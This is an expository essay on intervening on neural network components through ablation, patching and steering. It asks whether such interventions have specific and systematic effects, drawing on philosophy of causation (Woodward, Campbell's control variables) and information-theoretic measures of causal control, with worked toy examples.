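# Do interventions on neural network components have systematic, controllable effects on outputs?

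## How researchers intervene on a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the numbers in this arithmetic until the outputs are good. Anyone with full access to the program can intervene on it by stopping it partway, setting some of the intermediate numbers to chosen values, and letting the rest of the calculation run. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs internally, intervene to learn what a network's parts do, and sometimes to make the network behave differently.

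In some interventions, the output varies systematically with the value a researcher gives a component, as loudness varies with the position of a volume knob. A researcher who has tried a few values can then predict the effects of the rest. In other interventions, each new value may produce a different and unpredictable output. The philosopher John Campbell calls a cause that works like the knob a control variable. Whether neural networks contain control variables depends partly on experimental results and partly on what causation and control are.

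### From text to scores

Most of the experiments use language models with a design called the transformer. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, by Millière and Buckner, gives the example of "camembert", which might become "cam", "emb" and "ert". From these tokens, the model computes a score for every possible next token. It starts by converting each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, an activation vector that the model updates as it computes. Each position in the text has its own residual stream.

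The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. A head computes a "query" for the current position, and a "key" and a "value" for that position and each earlier one. Multiplying the query with the keys gives weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the values using these weights. For example, in the text "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", a type of head called an induction head puts its weight on the "sat" that followed the first "cat", and this raises the score of "sat" as the next token.

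The block after attention is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (one common choice turns negative numbers into zero), and shrinks the list back to the vector's original length. People usually call the entries of the longer list neurons.

Both blocks add their results to the running vector and leave what was there in place. If h₀ is the starting vector, and a and m are the outputs of attention and MLP, then

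hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

for each layer l. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out, it follows that the vector after any layer equals the starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. (The formula leaves out a step that rescales the vector.) A researcher can therefore take out one contribution, or exchange it, without touching the others.

At the end, the model multiplies the last position's vector by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, giving token i with logit zᵢ the probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). One run from text to logits is called a forward pass.

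A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input. A component is any part of the computation that a researcher can alter separately, such as a neuron, an attention head, the output of a whole layer, or a direction in activation space. A direction is a mixture of many entries of a vector in fixed proportions.

### Ablation, patching and steering

A toy model illustrates the three main operations. Its vocabulary has two tokens, "Paris" and "Berlin", and the two entries of its running vector are the logits for those tokens. On the prompt "The capital of France is", the vector starts at (1, 1) and the model's only attention head adds (3, 0), giving (4, 1). "Paris" leads by 3 logits, which softmax turns into a probability of 95%.

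Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its natural activation h with a value h\*, which is either zero or an average (h ← h\*). Setting the head's output to (0, 0) leaves (1, 1), and the probability of "Paris" falls to 50%. If the head's average output over many prompts is (1, 0.5), using that average instead gives (2, 1.5), and the probability of "Paris" is 62%. The head therefore looks less important when it is replaced with its average than with zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find the average slightly more principled, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, warn that the choice of replacement strongly influences which components seem to matter.

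In patching, the researcher also replaces a value, but takes h\* from a run on another input or constructs it. In the toy model, the head adds (0, 3) on the prompt "The capital of Germany is". The researcher stores that value, runs the France prompt again, and replaces the head's (3, 0) with (0, 3). The running vector becomes (1, 4), and the probability of "Paris" drops to 5%.

Patching is useful because the researcher can choose which difference to test by choosing the second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt locates those that process the language. A patch is called an interchange intervention when the researcher has a hypothesis about the network's algorithm and checks whether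 the new output matches the one the hypothesis predicts.

Steering adds a multiple of a fixed steering vector v to an activation without replacing it: h ← h + αv. The steering strength α sets how much of v to add. A common way to get v is to average the activations over prompts that express some concept and subtract the average over prompts that do not. In the toy model, we can add v = (−1, 1) to the running vector on the France prompt.

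| Steering strength α | Running vector | Logit difference, Paris minus Berlin | Probability of "Paris" | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 1) | 3 | 95% | Paris |
| 1 | (3, 2) | 1 | 73% | Paris |
| 2 | (2, 3) | −1 | 27% | Berlin |
| 3 | (1, 4) | −3 | 5% | Berlin |

The logit difference is 3 − 2α, so anyone could fill in the row for α = 1.5. The relationship is linear because the toy example was designed with nothing between the steered vector and the logits. In a real model, the altered vector usually passes through further layers with nonlinear functions, so the logit difference is not guaranteed to change linearly with α.

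All three operations take a few lines of code. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes TransformerLens, an open-source library that lets researchers store, change, delete or replace activations during a forward pass.

### Measuring the effect

Whether an effect looks smooth or abrupt depends in part on the measure, as the table's last three columns show for the same four runs. The logit difference falls by 2 at every step. The probability falls by 22 percentage points, then 46, then 22. The top answer changes only once, at the second step.

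Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most, because components add their contributions to the residual stream and the logits are close to a linear function of it. The change in probability depends on the starting point, so adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Exponentiating the logit difference between two answers gives the ratio of their probabilities. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5 on a task of choosing the correct name from two, which makes the correct name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one.

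The choice of metric can change a finding. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL to see where it retrieves facts. Their ratio for how heavily the effects fall on the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 for the logit difference. But the logit difference can mislead too, because a patch that merely damages the model pulls all the scores closer together. If the wrong answer was ahead, this looks like progress towards the right one.

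Other experiments let the model write at length. The researcher may then extract an answer from the text, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, and count how often it changes. Users care about this answer, but like the top answer in the table, it doesn't show effects too small to change it. For qualities such as politeness or coherence, people or another language model rate the text on a scale, so the result depends on the rater as well as the intervention.

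### Concepts as directions

The usual reason for expecting a sensible effect from adding one fixed vector is the linear representation hypothesis, on which concepts correspond to directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's prominence to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". If so, a single vector represents the step from male to female, and adding it to "king" should give a result near "queen". Such analogies worked less widely than this famous example suggests. GloVe, a set of word vectors, got 75% of them right on earlier tests but under 30% on a larger benchmark.

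The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network represents every feature it uses as a direction, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. Moving in one fixed direction can't follow a circle. The weak form covers only some features and has plenty of support. For example, amplifying one direction in the model Claude 3 Sonnet shifted its text towards the Golden Gate Bridge. But the weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that doesn't fit can be treated as one it doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the set of inputs. That seems right, and it means that successfully steering one concept is poor evidence that another can be steered.

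A direction may also represent more than the feature it is named after. Many researchers think that networks store more features than their vectors have entries, so the directions overlap, which they call superposition. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a vector estimated from contrasting examples can then capture other differences between those examples. If the polite prompts were also longer, adding the "politeness" vector may make the output longer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that directions can drift from layer to layer and that their magnitudes can saturate.

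### What an intervention shows about causes

The interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl have developed, explains what experiments like these can establish. It holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X changes Y while the other routes to Y stay fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. The barometer's reading is correlated with storms because air pressure affects both. Setting the dial by hand, regardless of the pressure, breaks that correlation and doesn't change the chance of a storm. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to a value, to distinguish it from observing that value.

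The change must also affect Y only through X. If patients recover because receiving a pill encourages them, the drug has not cured them. Networks make these conditions unusually easy to meet because a researcher can rerun the same input with one value overwritten and everything else in the program untouched. Mueller and colleagues define the effect as the output measure in the normal run minus the measure under do(V = v′), where V is the component and v′ is its new value. For the patch in the toy model, the effect is 3 − (−3) = 6.

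Steering fits the account slightly less well. Replacing an activation cuts the component off from its usual causes, whereas steering adds to the activation and leaves the prompt's influence in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of change a soft intervention and compares it to giving people random amounts of income in addition to their earnings. The experimenter sets α, but the resulting activation still varies with the prompt. If v carries length along with politeness, the experimenter can control exactly how much of v is added but can't use it to intervene on politeness alone.

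Researchers need to hold the other routes fixed because one route can compensate for another. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in transformers that take over when a researcher ablates the head that normally performs a task, and cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. A plain ablation therefore measures the total effect, including how the rest of the network responds. To isolate one route, researchers use path patching, which lets the altered activation reach only one chosen later component.

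### Decoding is not enough

Probing, an older method, reads a network's activations without changing them. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from the activations. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word they spell from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

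Experiments also show that activations a probe can decode don't always affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe can accurately decode the count from the image patches that contain the objects, but those activations have no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the same patches do influence the answer, but the probe decodes the count from them poorly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks features of a language model's activations by their weight in a probe and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Ablating features that ranked high on both flipped the output far more often than ablating the same number of features that ranked high only on probe weight. In a toy transformer, *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found ordinary regression probes, fitted on exhaustive data,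 that decoded their target well along directions where interventions failed.

Probing and intervention can also agree. Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. As Lee and colleagues recount, linear probes could tell black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but could tell the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. Researchers then added the "current player" direction at a single square, and the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which showed that the model used the direction the probe had found.

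Still, the interventionist criterion is weak, since it requires only that some intervention on X changes Y. Unplugging a radio and turning its volume knob both change how loud it is, so both count. So does removing any attention head whose absence garbles the text, or adding any random vector large enough to disrupt a sentence. Meeting the criterion is therefore not enough to show that a component controls the output. Barez and colleagues caution that even a mechanism that has passed causal tests may give no reliable control over the behaviour it produces.

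## Specific effects and systematic effects

A radio's on/off switch and its tuning dial both meet the interventionist criterion, because moving either one changes what comes out of the speaker. But the switch only turns the sound on or off, while the dial lets a listener choose among stations. Woodward uses the dial as his example of a highly specific cause, and he analyzed this kind of specificity in 2010.

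### Fine-grained influence

Suppose F maps each possible state of a cause C to the state of an effect E that would follow if someone set C to that state. Stegmann (2014), in *Causal control and genetic causation*, quotes Woodward's conditions on C, E and F. C and E must each have several possible states. F must be a function or close to one, so that setting C to the same state doesn't lead to different states of E on different occasions. Not too many states of C may lead to the same state of E, and most states of E must be reachable from some state of C.

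Specificity is a matter of degree on this definition, and a cause is maximally specific when F is one-to-one (no two settings share an output) and onto (every output has a setting). A tuning dial comes fairly close. The power switch is much less specific, since it has only two positions, and turning it on produces whichever station the dial selects.

Philosophers of biology have used the definition to explain why DNA seems to play a special role among the many molecules a cell needs. Stegmann discusses the copying of DNA, in which an existing strand serves as a template and an enzyme called polymerase attaches new bases (DNA's four chemical letters) to the growing copy. The copy depends on both, but changing a base in the template from adenine to guanine changes the matching base in the copy from thymine to cytosine, while adding or removing polymerase only affects whether the copy grows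 at all.

An ablation that compares a component's presence with its absence treats the component like a power switch, with only two settings. To find out whether the component has a specific effect, a researcher must try many values. In the toy model, the attention head's value from the France prompt produced "Paris" and its value from the Germany prompt produced "Berlin". If values from fifty countries' prompts produced fifty different capitals, the head would be a highly specific cause of the answer.

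### Number of effects, stability and proportionality

Woodward also uses "specificity" for a relation between one cause and one effect. *Specificity of association in epidemiology* (Blanchard, 2022) explains this as one-to-one specificity, meaning that within some range of variables, X is the only cause of Y and Y is the only effect of X. This is easy to confuse with a one-to-one mapping, in which each position of a dial has its own station. A dial that also changed the volume could still have this mapping, but it would lack one-to-one specificity, which requires that the dial change only the station and that nothing else change the station.

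Epidemiologists have long argued about whether having few effects is evidence of causation. In 1965 Bradford Hill observed that nickel refiners had high rates of lung and nose cancer but not of other serious diseases, and he took this as strong evidence that nickel was the cause. Blanchard argues that epidemiologists consider how similar the effects are as well as how many there are. Hill treated nickel as specific even though it was linked to two cancers, but he called the diseases that unpasteurised milk can cause, such as scarlet fever, tuberculosis and dysentery, a "disparate galaxy". By the same standard, a steering vector that makes text more polite and more formal is more specific than one that makes text more polite and the arithmetic worse, although each has two effects.

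The number of effects we count also depends on what we treat as a single cause. Blanchard recalls that smoking looked like an unspecific cause until people pointed out that tobacco smoke contains many chemicals, each of which might have its own effects. A direction in activation space that mixes several features could look unspecific for the same reason.

Having many effects isn't always a defect, because the effects can work together. Weber's *Coherent Causal Control* gives the example of insulin, which makes organs take up glucose, makes liver and muscle cells store it, promotes the synthesis of fatty acids and inhibits their breakdown. Together these changes put the metabolism into storage mode. If insulin promoted both the synthesis and the breakdown of fatty acids, it would have just as many effects, but they would work against each other.

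Stability is the range of background conditions under which a causal relation holds. Stegmann notes that striking a match causes a fire only if there is enough oxygen. For a component of a language model, the most obvious background condition is the prompt.

A description of a cause is proportionate if it includes the relevant detail and no more. *Interventionism and the Exclusion Problem* (Bassi 2013) discusses an example from Christian List and Peter Menzies, in which patients recover if and only if they take at least 150 mg of a drug. "At least 50 mg" is too loose a description of the cause because patients on 100 mg don't recover, and "exactly 150 mg" is too narrow because patients on 200 mg do. Bassi then imagines a doctor who wants to know why a patient recovered in five days rather than three or seven. If the speed of recovery depends on the exact dose, "exactly 150 mg" is the proportionate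 answer.

### The shuffled dial

A cause can do well on all these criteria and still be awkward to use. Suppose a radio has six dial positions and receives six stations. The table compares an ordinary dial with one whose positions are wired in shuffled order.

| Position | Ordinary dial (MHz) | Shuffled dial (MHz) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 100 |
| 2 | 92 | 88 |
| 3 | 96 | 108 |
| 4 | 100 | 96 |
| 5 | 104 | 92 |
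| 6 | 108 | 104 |

Both dials are maximally specific. On each, a position always gives the same station, no two positions share a station, and every station has a position. The shuffled dial can be just as stable as the ordinary one, and its position is just as proportionate to the station.

The difference shows when someone has tried positions 1, 2, 4 and 5 and wants to predict the frequencies at positions 3 and 6. On the ordinary dial, the frequency at position p is 84 + 4p, so positions 3 and 6 should give 96 and 108. On the shuffled dial, the four results follow no apparent rule. Someone who already has the list of stations can work out that the remaining frequencies must be 104 and 108, but not which position gives which frequency.

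A radio dial with shuffled stations has a specific effect because different settings produce different outputs. An ordinary dial also has a systematic effect because its outputs preserve relations among its settings, such as order and distance, so the outputs of untried settings can be predicted. Six stations can be assigned to six positions in 720 ways. All are maximally specific, but only two put the stations in order, rising or falling.

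Woodward adapted his definition from the philosopher David Lewis, who defined "influence" in terms of what would happen under a range of "not-too-distant alterations" of the cause. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, notes that Woodward dropped this limit on the size of the changes, and suspects that doing so gives up one of the main strengths of Lewis's idea. However, restoring the limit wouldn't exclude the shuffled dial. Lewis limits how much the cause changes, but requires only that at least some of the alterations of the effect differ. The shuffled dial meets this requirement, because turning it one position at a time changes the frequency by 12, 20, 12, 4 and 12 MHz.

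Some outputs, such as the four DNA bases, have no relevant order, so the rule that pairs adenine with thymine and guanine with cytosine can neither preserve nor scramble one. But the rule applies to each base separately, so a biologist who knows it can predict the copy of a long template that nobody has made. Two templates that differ in one base also yield copies that differ in one base. The mechanism's effect is therefore merely specific for single bases but systematic for whole sequences.

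### Campbell's control variables

Campbell asks for more than specificity. He says that interventions on a control variable have "large, specific and systematic" effects. Bassi quotes his suggestion that when we look for the right level at which to describe a complex system, we are looking for its "control panel" with respect to the outcomes that interest us. A radio's dials belong to the control panel because there is a "systematic function" from their positions to the output. Campbell grants that tampering with the circuitry would also change the output, perhaps by destroying the radio, but he excludes the state of the circuitry from the control panel because these changes follow no systematic function.

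The phrases that Bassi quotes don't define "systematic". The blog post *campbell's causal control criteria* lists four criteria from a talk that Campbell gave in Oxford the night before, though the blogger didn't remember all of them. The four are the absence of gratuitous redundancy, a total mapping of causes onto effects, a dose response, and ready computability. The shuffled dial has no redundant positions and its mapping is total. But it has no dose response, in which more of the cause brings steadily more of the effect, or steadily less, and its stations can't be computed from a rule simpler than the table itself. A volume knob, the post's own example of a control variable, meets all four criteria. If the list is accurate, it would explain why Campbell asks for effects that are systematic as well as specific.

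Bassi interprets him differently, and argues that being a control variable amounts to being proportionate to the effect. That seems to leave out dose response. The shuffled dial has no dose response, yet its positions are proportionate to the stations, because each difference in position affects which station plays and no relevant detail is missing.

Campbell introduced control variables to defend the idea that mental states cause actions. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had challenged this idea with the exclusion problem. If every physical event, such as the movement of an arm, already has a sufficient physical cause, desires and intentions seem to have nothing left to cause. Campbell replies with a story about a Martian physicist who knows every physical fact about human beings but doesn't realise that they have minds. The Martian sees people gather for a colloquium every Friday at 11am and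 looks for the cause. No physical process is a control variable for the gathering. The Martian could construct an enormous variable from the complete microphysical state of everyone who attends and their surroundings, but interventions on it wouldn't have systematic effects on the time of the gathering either.

But the time and place everyone agreed on is a psychological control variable. If they had agreed on noon, they would have come at noon. Campbell concludes that the gathering has a psychological cause and no physical one. He denies that whatever determines an event must be its cause but, as Bassi explains, he doesn't seem to deny that earlier physical events were enough to determine where everyone went.

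A language model's complete set of activations at a given layer determines the scores that follow, just as the particles determine the gathering in the Martian example, but an arbitrary change to thousands of those activations may not change the scores systematically. A smaller component might still give systematic control over the scores, as the agreed time does over the gathering. Campbell treats whether physical control variables exist as an empirical question to settle case by case, and the same approach suits neurons, heads and directions.

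### Relabelling the outputs

We can make any one-to-one mapping preserve order by renaming its outputs. If we call the stations on the shuffled dial A to F, in the order in which the dial reaches them, the dial runs from A to F. More generally, we can define output y as "lower" than output y′ whenever the setting that produces y is lower than the setting that produces y′, and the mapping then preserves order by definition. We can define distances between outputs in the same way. So it may seem that every maximally specific effect is systematic under some description, and that the distinction between specific and systematic effects is only about names.

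The interventionist account doesn't prevent this by itself. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that the account lacks effective constraints on which variables an explanation may use. As a result, she says, it either doesn't rank high-level explanations above low-level ones or favors explanations so high-level that they are almost vacuous.

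The ordering of the outputs must not depend on the intervention under test. Frequency meets this condition because an engineer can measure a station's frequency without knowing anything about the dial, and the same ordering works for every radio. The order A to F came from one dial and would be useless on a radio with a different shuffle. The settings also need an independent order, because otherwise someone could make the shuffled dial look orderly by renumbering its settings.

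Relabelling also doesn't help predict what an untried position will do, because someone has to turn the dial to position 3 and listen before they know which station to call C. If a researcher fixes the ordering first, tries some of the settings and predicts the rest, the predictions can fail, and for a shuffled dial they usually will.

A more practical problem arises when researchers choose an ordering after seeing the results. Suppose three values of a component make a model answer "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome". We could order these cities alphabetically, by population, by latitude or by age, all without reference to the component. If the answers came in random order, they would have a 1 in 3 chance of running consistently up or down any one of these orderings, so a researcher who tried a few would probably find one that fitted. With six answers the chance is 1 in 360, so results are much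 less likely to fit an ordering by luck if it is chosen in advance and tested on many values.

An effect can also look more systematic on one reasonable measure than on another. When we steered the toy model, the logit difference and the probability of "Paris" both fell at every step, but only the logit difference fell by equal amounts. A claim about the order of the outputs is safer than a claim about the distances between them, because it stays true under any rescaling that preserves their order.

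### Is the criterion too human?

According to the blog post, at least two people at the Oxford talk worried that Campbell's account was anthropocentric. He seemed to draw a conclusion about what causation is from premises about which explanations people find satisfying.

Bassi makes a similar objection using the colloquium example. Each person's total neurophysiological state isn't a control variable when we ask why people gathered at 11am and not at noon. Bassi argues that it becomes one when we ask why they gathered at all, because interventions on it are then systematically associated with whether the colloquium takes place. On Campbell's account, whether the brain states are a cause would then depend on which question we ask. Bassi considers this unacceptable, because whether our thoughts cause our actions shouldn't depend on what someone wants to know.

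The blog post defends Campbell with a Wittgensteinian argument. It argues that the concept of a cause gets its meaning from the situations in which people cite causes, so philosophers who stretch it to cover every dependence between microphysical states must justify doing so. This has some force against the idea that real causation must be microphysical. It gives less support to systematicity as a requirement, because people often cite causes that have no dose response. For example, a nail causes a flat tyre, and unplugging a radio causes silence. Bassi notes that Campbell's requirement even allows some physical events to have no cause.

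Woodward avoids the problem by keeping the weak criterion for causation and using features such as proportionality to distinguish better causal explanations from worse ones. We can treat systematicity the same way. The circuitry and the dial then both cause the sound, and the dial is also a convenient way to control it. In his later book *Causation with a Human Face*, Woodward urges philosophers to study how causal relationships differ from each other as well as how they differ from non-causal ones, and the commentary *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* broadly agrees.

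Human interests still determine which outcome we ask about and may determine how we order it. This is harmless, because once those choices are made, whether the dial's positions correspond to the outcome doesn't depend on our interests. The two doctors in the drug example can agree about what every dose does even though they want different descriptions of it.

Many of the qualities that people want to control in a language model's outputs, such as politeness, depend on human judgement. A steering vector can have a systematic effect on politeness only relative to those judgements. The control can still be real even though the result depends on the raters, as any measurement of politeness does.

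### Partly ordered effects

If we swap two neighbouring stations on the ordinary dial, 14 of the 15 pairs of positions are still in the right order. On the shuffled dial, 8 of the 15 pairs are in order, about what chance would give. Many dials fall in between. A dial can also be orderly over only part of its range, like a volume knob that does nothing for the first few degrees and stops making the sound louder well before the end.

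Intermediate cases are another reason not to require that causes have systematic effects. Suppose someone turns the ordinary dial into the shuffled one by swapping two stations at a time. If only control variables are causes, then at some point a single swap must stop the dial from being a cause of which station plays, even though turning it still changes the station every time. It's much more natural to say that the dial remains a cause throughout, while its effects gradually become harder to predict.

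When someone calls a component of a neural network a control variable, it makes sense to ask which output it controls, over what range of settings, and on which prompts. For example, a steering vector might make replies steadily more polite up to a strength of 4 but produce gibberish at a strength of 10. It would be a control variable for politeness only at low strengths, because its effect at high strengths would be closer to disabling the model than adjusting it.

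## Measuring how finely and how regularly a cause sets its effect

Specificity and systematicity both come in degrees, so a researcher comparing two components needs to measure both. Information theory provides a good measure of specificity. Systematicity is harder to measure because the experimenter must first decide how close different outputs are to each other.

### Specificity in bits

The entropy of a variable is the uncertainty about its value. If E takes the value e with probability p(e), its entropy in bits is

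H(E) = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e)

Eight equally likely outputs have an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which one occurred. An output that is certain to occur has an entropy of zero.

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another. It doesn't distinguish causes from correlates, since a barometer's reading carries information about storms. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, therefore calculate it between interventions on the cause and the resulting effect:

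I(Ĉ; E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

The hat means that we set C instead of observing it. H(E) is the entropy of the effect over all the interventions, and H(E | Ĉ) is the average entropy that remains once we know the setting. If repeating a setting always gives the same output, H(E | Ĉ) is zero. If different settings also always give different outputs, the measure reaches its maximum, which corresponds to Woodward's maximal specificity.

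Griffiths and colleagues used the measure to compare coding DNA with other factors in a simple model of how cells make messenger RNA. By this measure, one base in the DNA template with four equally likely values can carry 2 bits to the copy, and ten such bases can carry 20, while the presence or absence of polymerase can carry at most 1 bit.

A higher specificity score doesn't always identify the cause that supplies the instructions. Biologists call a protein "permissive" if it only triggers a process, such as the growth of a body part, and the cells already contain the instructions. Calcott built a model of development and found that comparing the specificity of two causes was not enough to distinguish permissive causes from instructive ones (*Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, 2017). He recommends analysing how the causes interact. The same problem could arise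 in a network if one component triggers a behaviour and others determine its details.

### The choice of interventions

Griffiths and colleagues also show that specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the cause's settings. Suppose a radio dial has eight positions, each wired to a different station. With the wiring unchanged, the dial's specificity is 3 bits if an experimenter uses all eight positions equally often, 1 bit if she uses only the first two equally often, and 0.56 bits if she leaves the dial at position 1 on 93% of trials and uses each of the others on 1%.

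For a neuron, one option is to make every value in some range equally likely, which measures what an experimenter could do by setting the neuron's value. Another is to use the values that occur on ordinary text, which measures how much the neuron's usual variation matters. A neuron that is almost always near zero but has strong and varied effects when active would score high on the first measure and low on the second.

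Activations are also continuous, so researchers usually sort them into bins before calculating the entropy. With 8 bins for the settings, no component can score above 3 bits, and with 256 bins the limit is 8 bits. Recording only which of two answers ranked higher limits the score to 1 bit. A comparison between two components is therefore fair only if the experimenter bins their settings and records their outputs in the same way.

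### Causal information gain

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, build the choice of interventions into their definition. An "intervention protocol" X′ gives the probability of each setting of X, and the causal information gain is

I_c(Y | do(X ~ X′)) = H(Y) − average of H(Y | do(X = x))

where H(Y) is the entropy of the outcome when nobody intervenes, and the average is over the protocol. In their example, an ice-cream shop's sales depend on the weather and on advertising, and warm weather also makes people wear shorts. The number of people in shorts carries 0.56 bits of ordinary mutual information about sales, and advertising carries only 0.41. But making people wear shorts has a causal information gain of zero, while the gain from advertising is still 0.41.

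Simoes and colleagues present this as a generalisation of the measure from Griffiths and colleagues. However, the gain is calculated from the outcome's natural uncertainty, which can give odd results in a network. Suppose a model names eight different capitals on eight equally common prompts, so that H(Y) is 3 bits. An ablation that makes it answer "the" on every prompt removes all the uncertainty and has a gain of 3 bits, although it gives the researcher no choice of output. Now suppose the researcher uses a single prompt, which the model always answers with "Paris". There is no uncertainty to remove, so even a component whose settings reliably produce eight different capitals has a gain of zero. The mutual information between interventions and outputs gives more sensible scores of 0 bits for the ablation and 3 bits for the component.

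*Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) proves that the gain can be negative, because some interventions make the outcome less certain. It also shows that the gain can grow along a causal chain. In one example, an intervention has a gain of 0.5 bits for an intermediate variable and 1 bit for the final one. The intervention leaves two intermediate values possible, but both lead to the same result. A component with a small gain for the next layer could therefore have a large one for the answer.

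Causal information gain measures how certain an intervention makes the outcome. The mutual information between interventions and effects is a better measure of whether different settings give different outputs.

### Effective information in small networks

Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, applied the interventional version of mutual information to whole layers. They set every neuron in a layer to an independent random value, with all values equally likely, and measured how much information the next layer carried about the result. They call this the effective information:

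EI = I(L₁; L₂) | do(L₁ = Hᵐᵃˣ)

L₁ and L₂ are the two layers, and Hᵐᵃˣ is the distribution with the highest entropy.

For a single connection between two neurons, effective information first rises and then falls as the weight grows. The second neuron hardly responds when the weight is small, and when it is very large, most inputs push the neuron to the limit of its range, where further changes have no effect. If the second neuron uses a sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, effective information peaks at a weight of about 2.72. The largest weights in a network therefore don't necessarily give the finest control.

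When several neurons feed into the same one, their effects overlap and information is lost. Mattsson and colleagues define a layer's sensitivity as the information its connections would carry separately, and its degeneracy as the amount lost to overlap. Effective information is sensitivity minus degeneracy.

They then tracked these quantities while training small networks to classify iris flowers and handwritten digits. In three runs on each task, effective information changed most when the network's error was falling fastest, and was mostly flat once the network started to overfit. The layers of the digit networks also came to differ more in sensitivity and degeneracy than those of the flower networks, while redundant extra layers hardly changed. Mattsson and colleagues suggest that this differentiation may help networks generalise, but two tasks are too few to establish this.

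The calculation takes a lot of compute. To make it feasible, the experiment shrank the digit images to 5 × 5 pixels, left out half of the digits, and used layers of six neurons after the input. It still required ten million random samples. The activation vectors of current language models have thousands of entries, and setting each one independently would mostly produce combinations that never occur on real text.

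Later work has studied related measures. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a measure of "causal emergence" dipped early in training, then rose, and correlated with how well networks generalised. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) proposes a new theory in the same tradition and suggests using it for AI interpretability.

### Same information, different order

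None of this shows whether the outputs follow any order. Suppose a component has eight equally likely settings. Taken in order, they produce outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 in one network, and 4, 7, 1, 6, 3, 8, 2 and 5 in another. Both mappings carry 3 bits, as do all 40,320 one-to-one pairings of the eight settings with the eight outputs, because entropy depends only on the outputs' probabilities, not their values.

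Spearman's rank correlation does measure order. It is 1 if the outputs rise with every step, −1 if they fall with every step, and around 0 if there is no overall trend. When there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of settings and d is the difference between a setting's rank and its output's rank. In the first mapping every d is zero, so ρ = 1. In the second, the squared differences are 9, 25, 4, 4, 4, 4, 25 and 9, which add up to 84. Since 6 × 84 and 8 × 63 are both 504, ρ is exactly 0.

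An effect can be systematic even if the rank correlation ρ between setting and output is low. Suppose settings 1 to 8 run from a very negative film review to a very positive one, and the output is how strongly worded the review is. The outputs might be 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The falling half cancels the rising half, so ρ is 0, yet the output at setting s is exactly |s − 4.5| + 0.5.

Circular outputs, such as compass points or days of the week, cause a different problem. If we number the eight compass points clockwise from north, and a component's successive settings produce points 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 1 and 2, each setting points 45° clockwise of the one before. But ρ is −0.14, because the step from north-west (8) to north (1) counts as a fall of seven places. If we had started numbering at east, ρ would be 1.

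### Matching distances

A more general test is to measure the distance between each pair of settings and the distance between their outputs, then correlate the two sets of distances. Eight settings give 28 pairs. The table gives the results for the four mappings, using distances around the circle for the compass points and for the settings that produce them.

| Mapping | Outputs at settings 1 to 8 | Information (bits) | Rank correlation | Distance correlation |
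|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Shuffled | 4, 7, 1, 6, 3, 8, 2, 5 | 3 | 0 | −0.33 |
| V-shaped | 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Circular | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2 | 3 | −0.14 | 1 |

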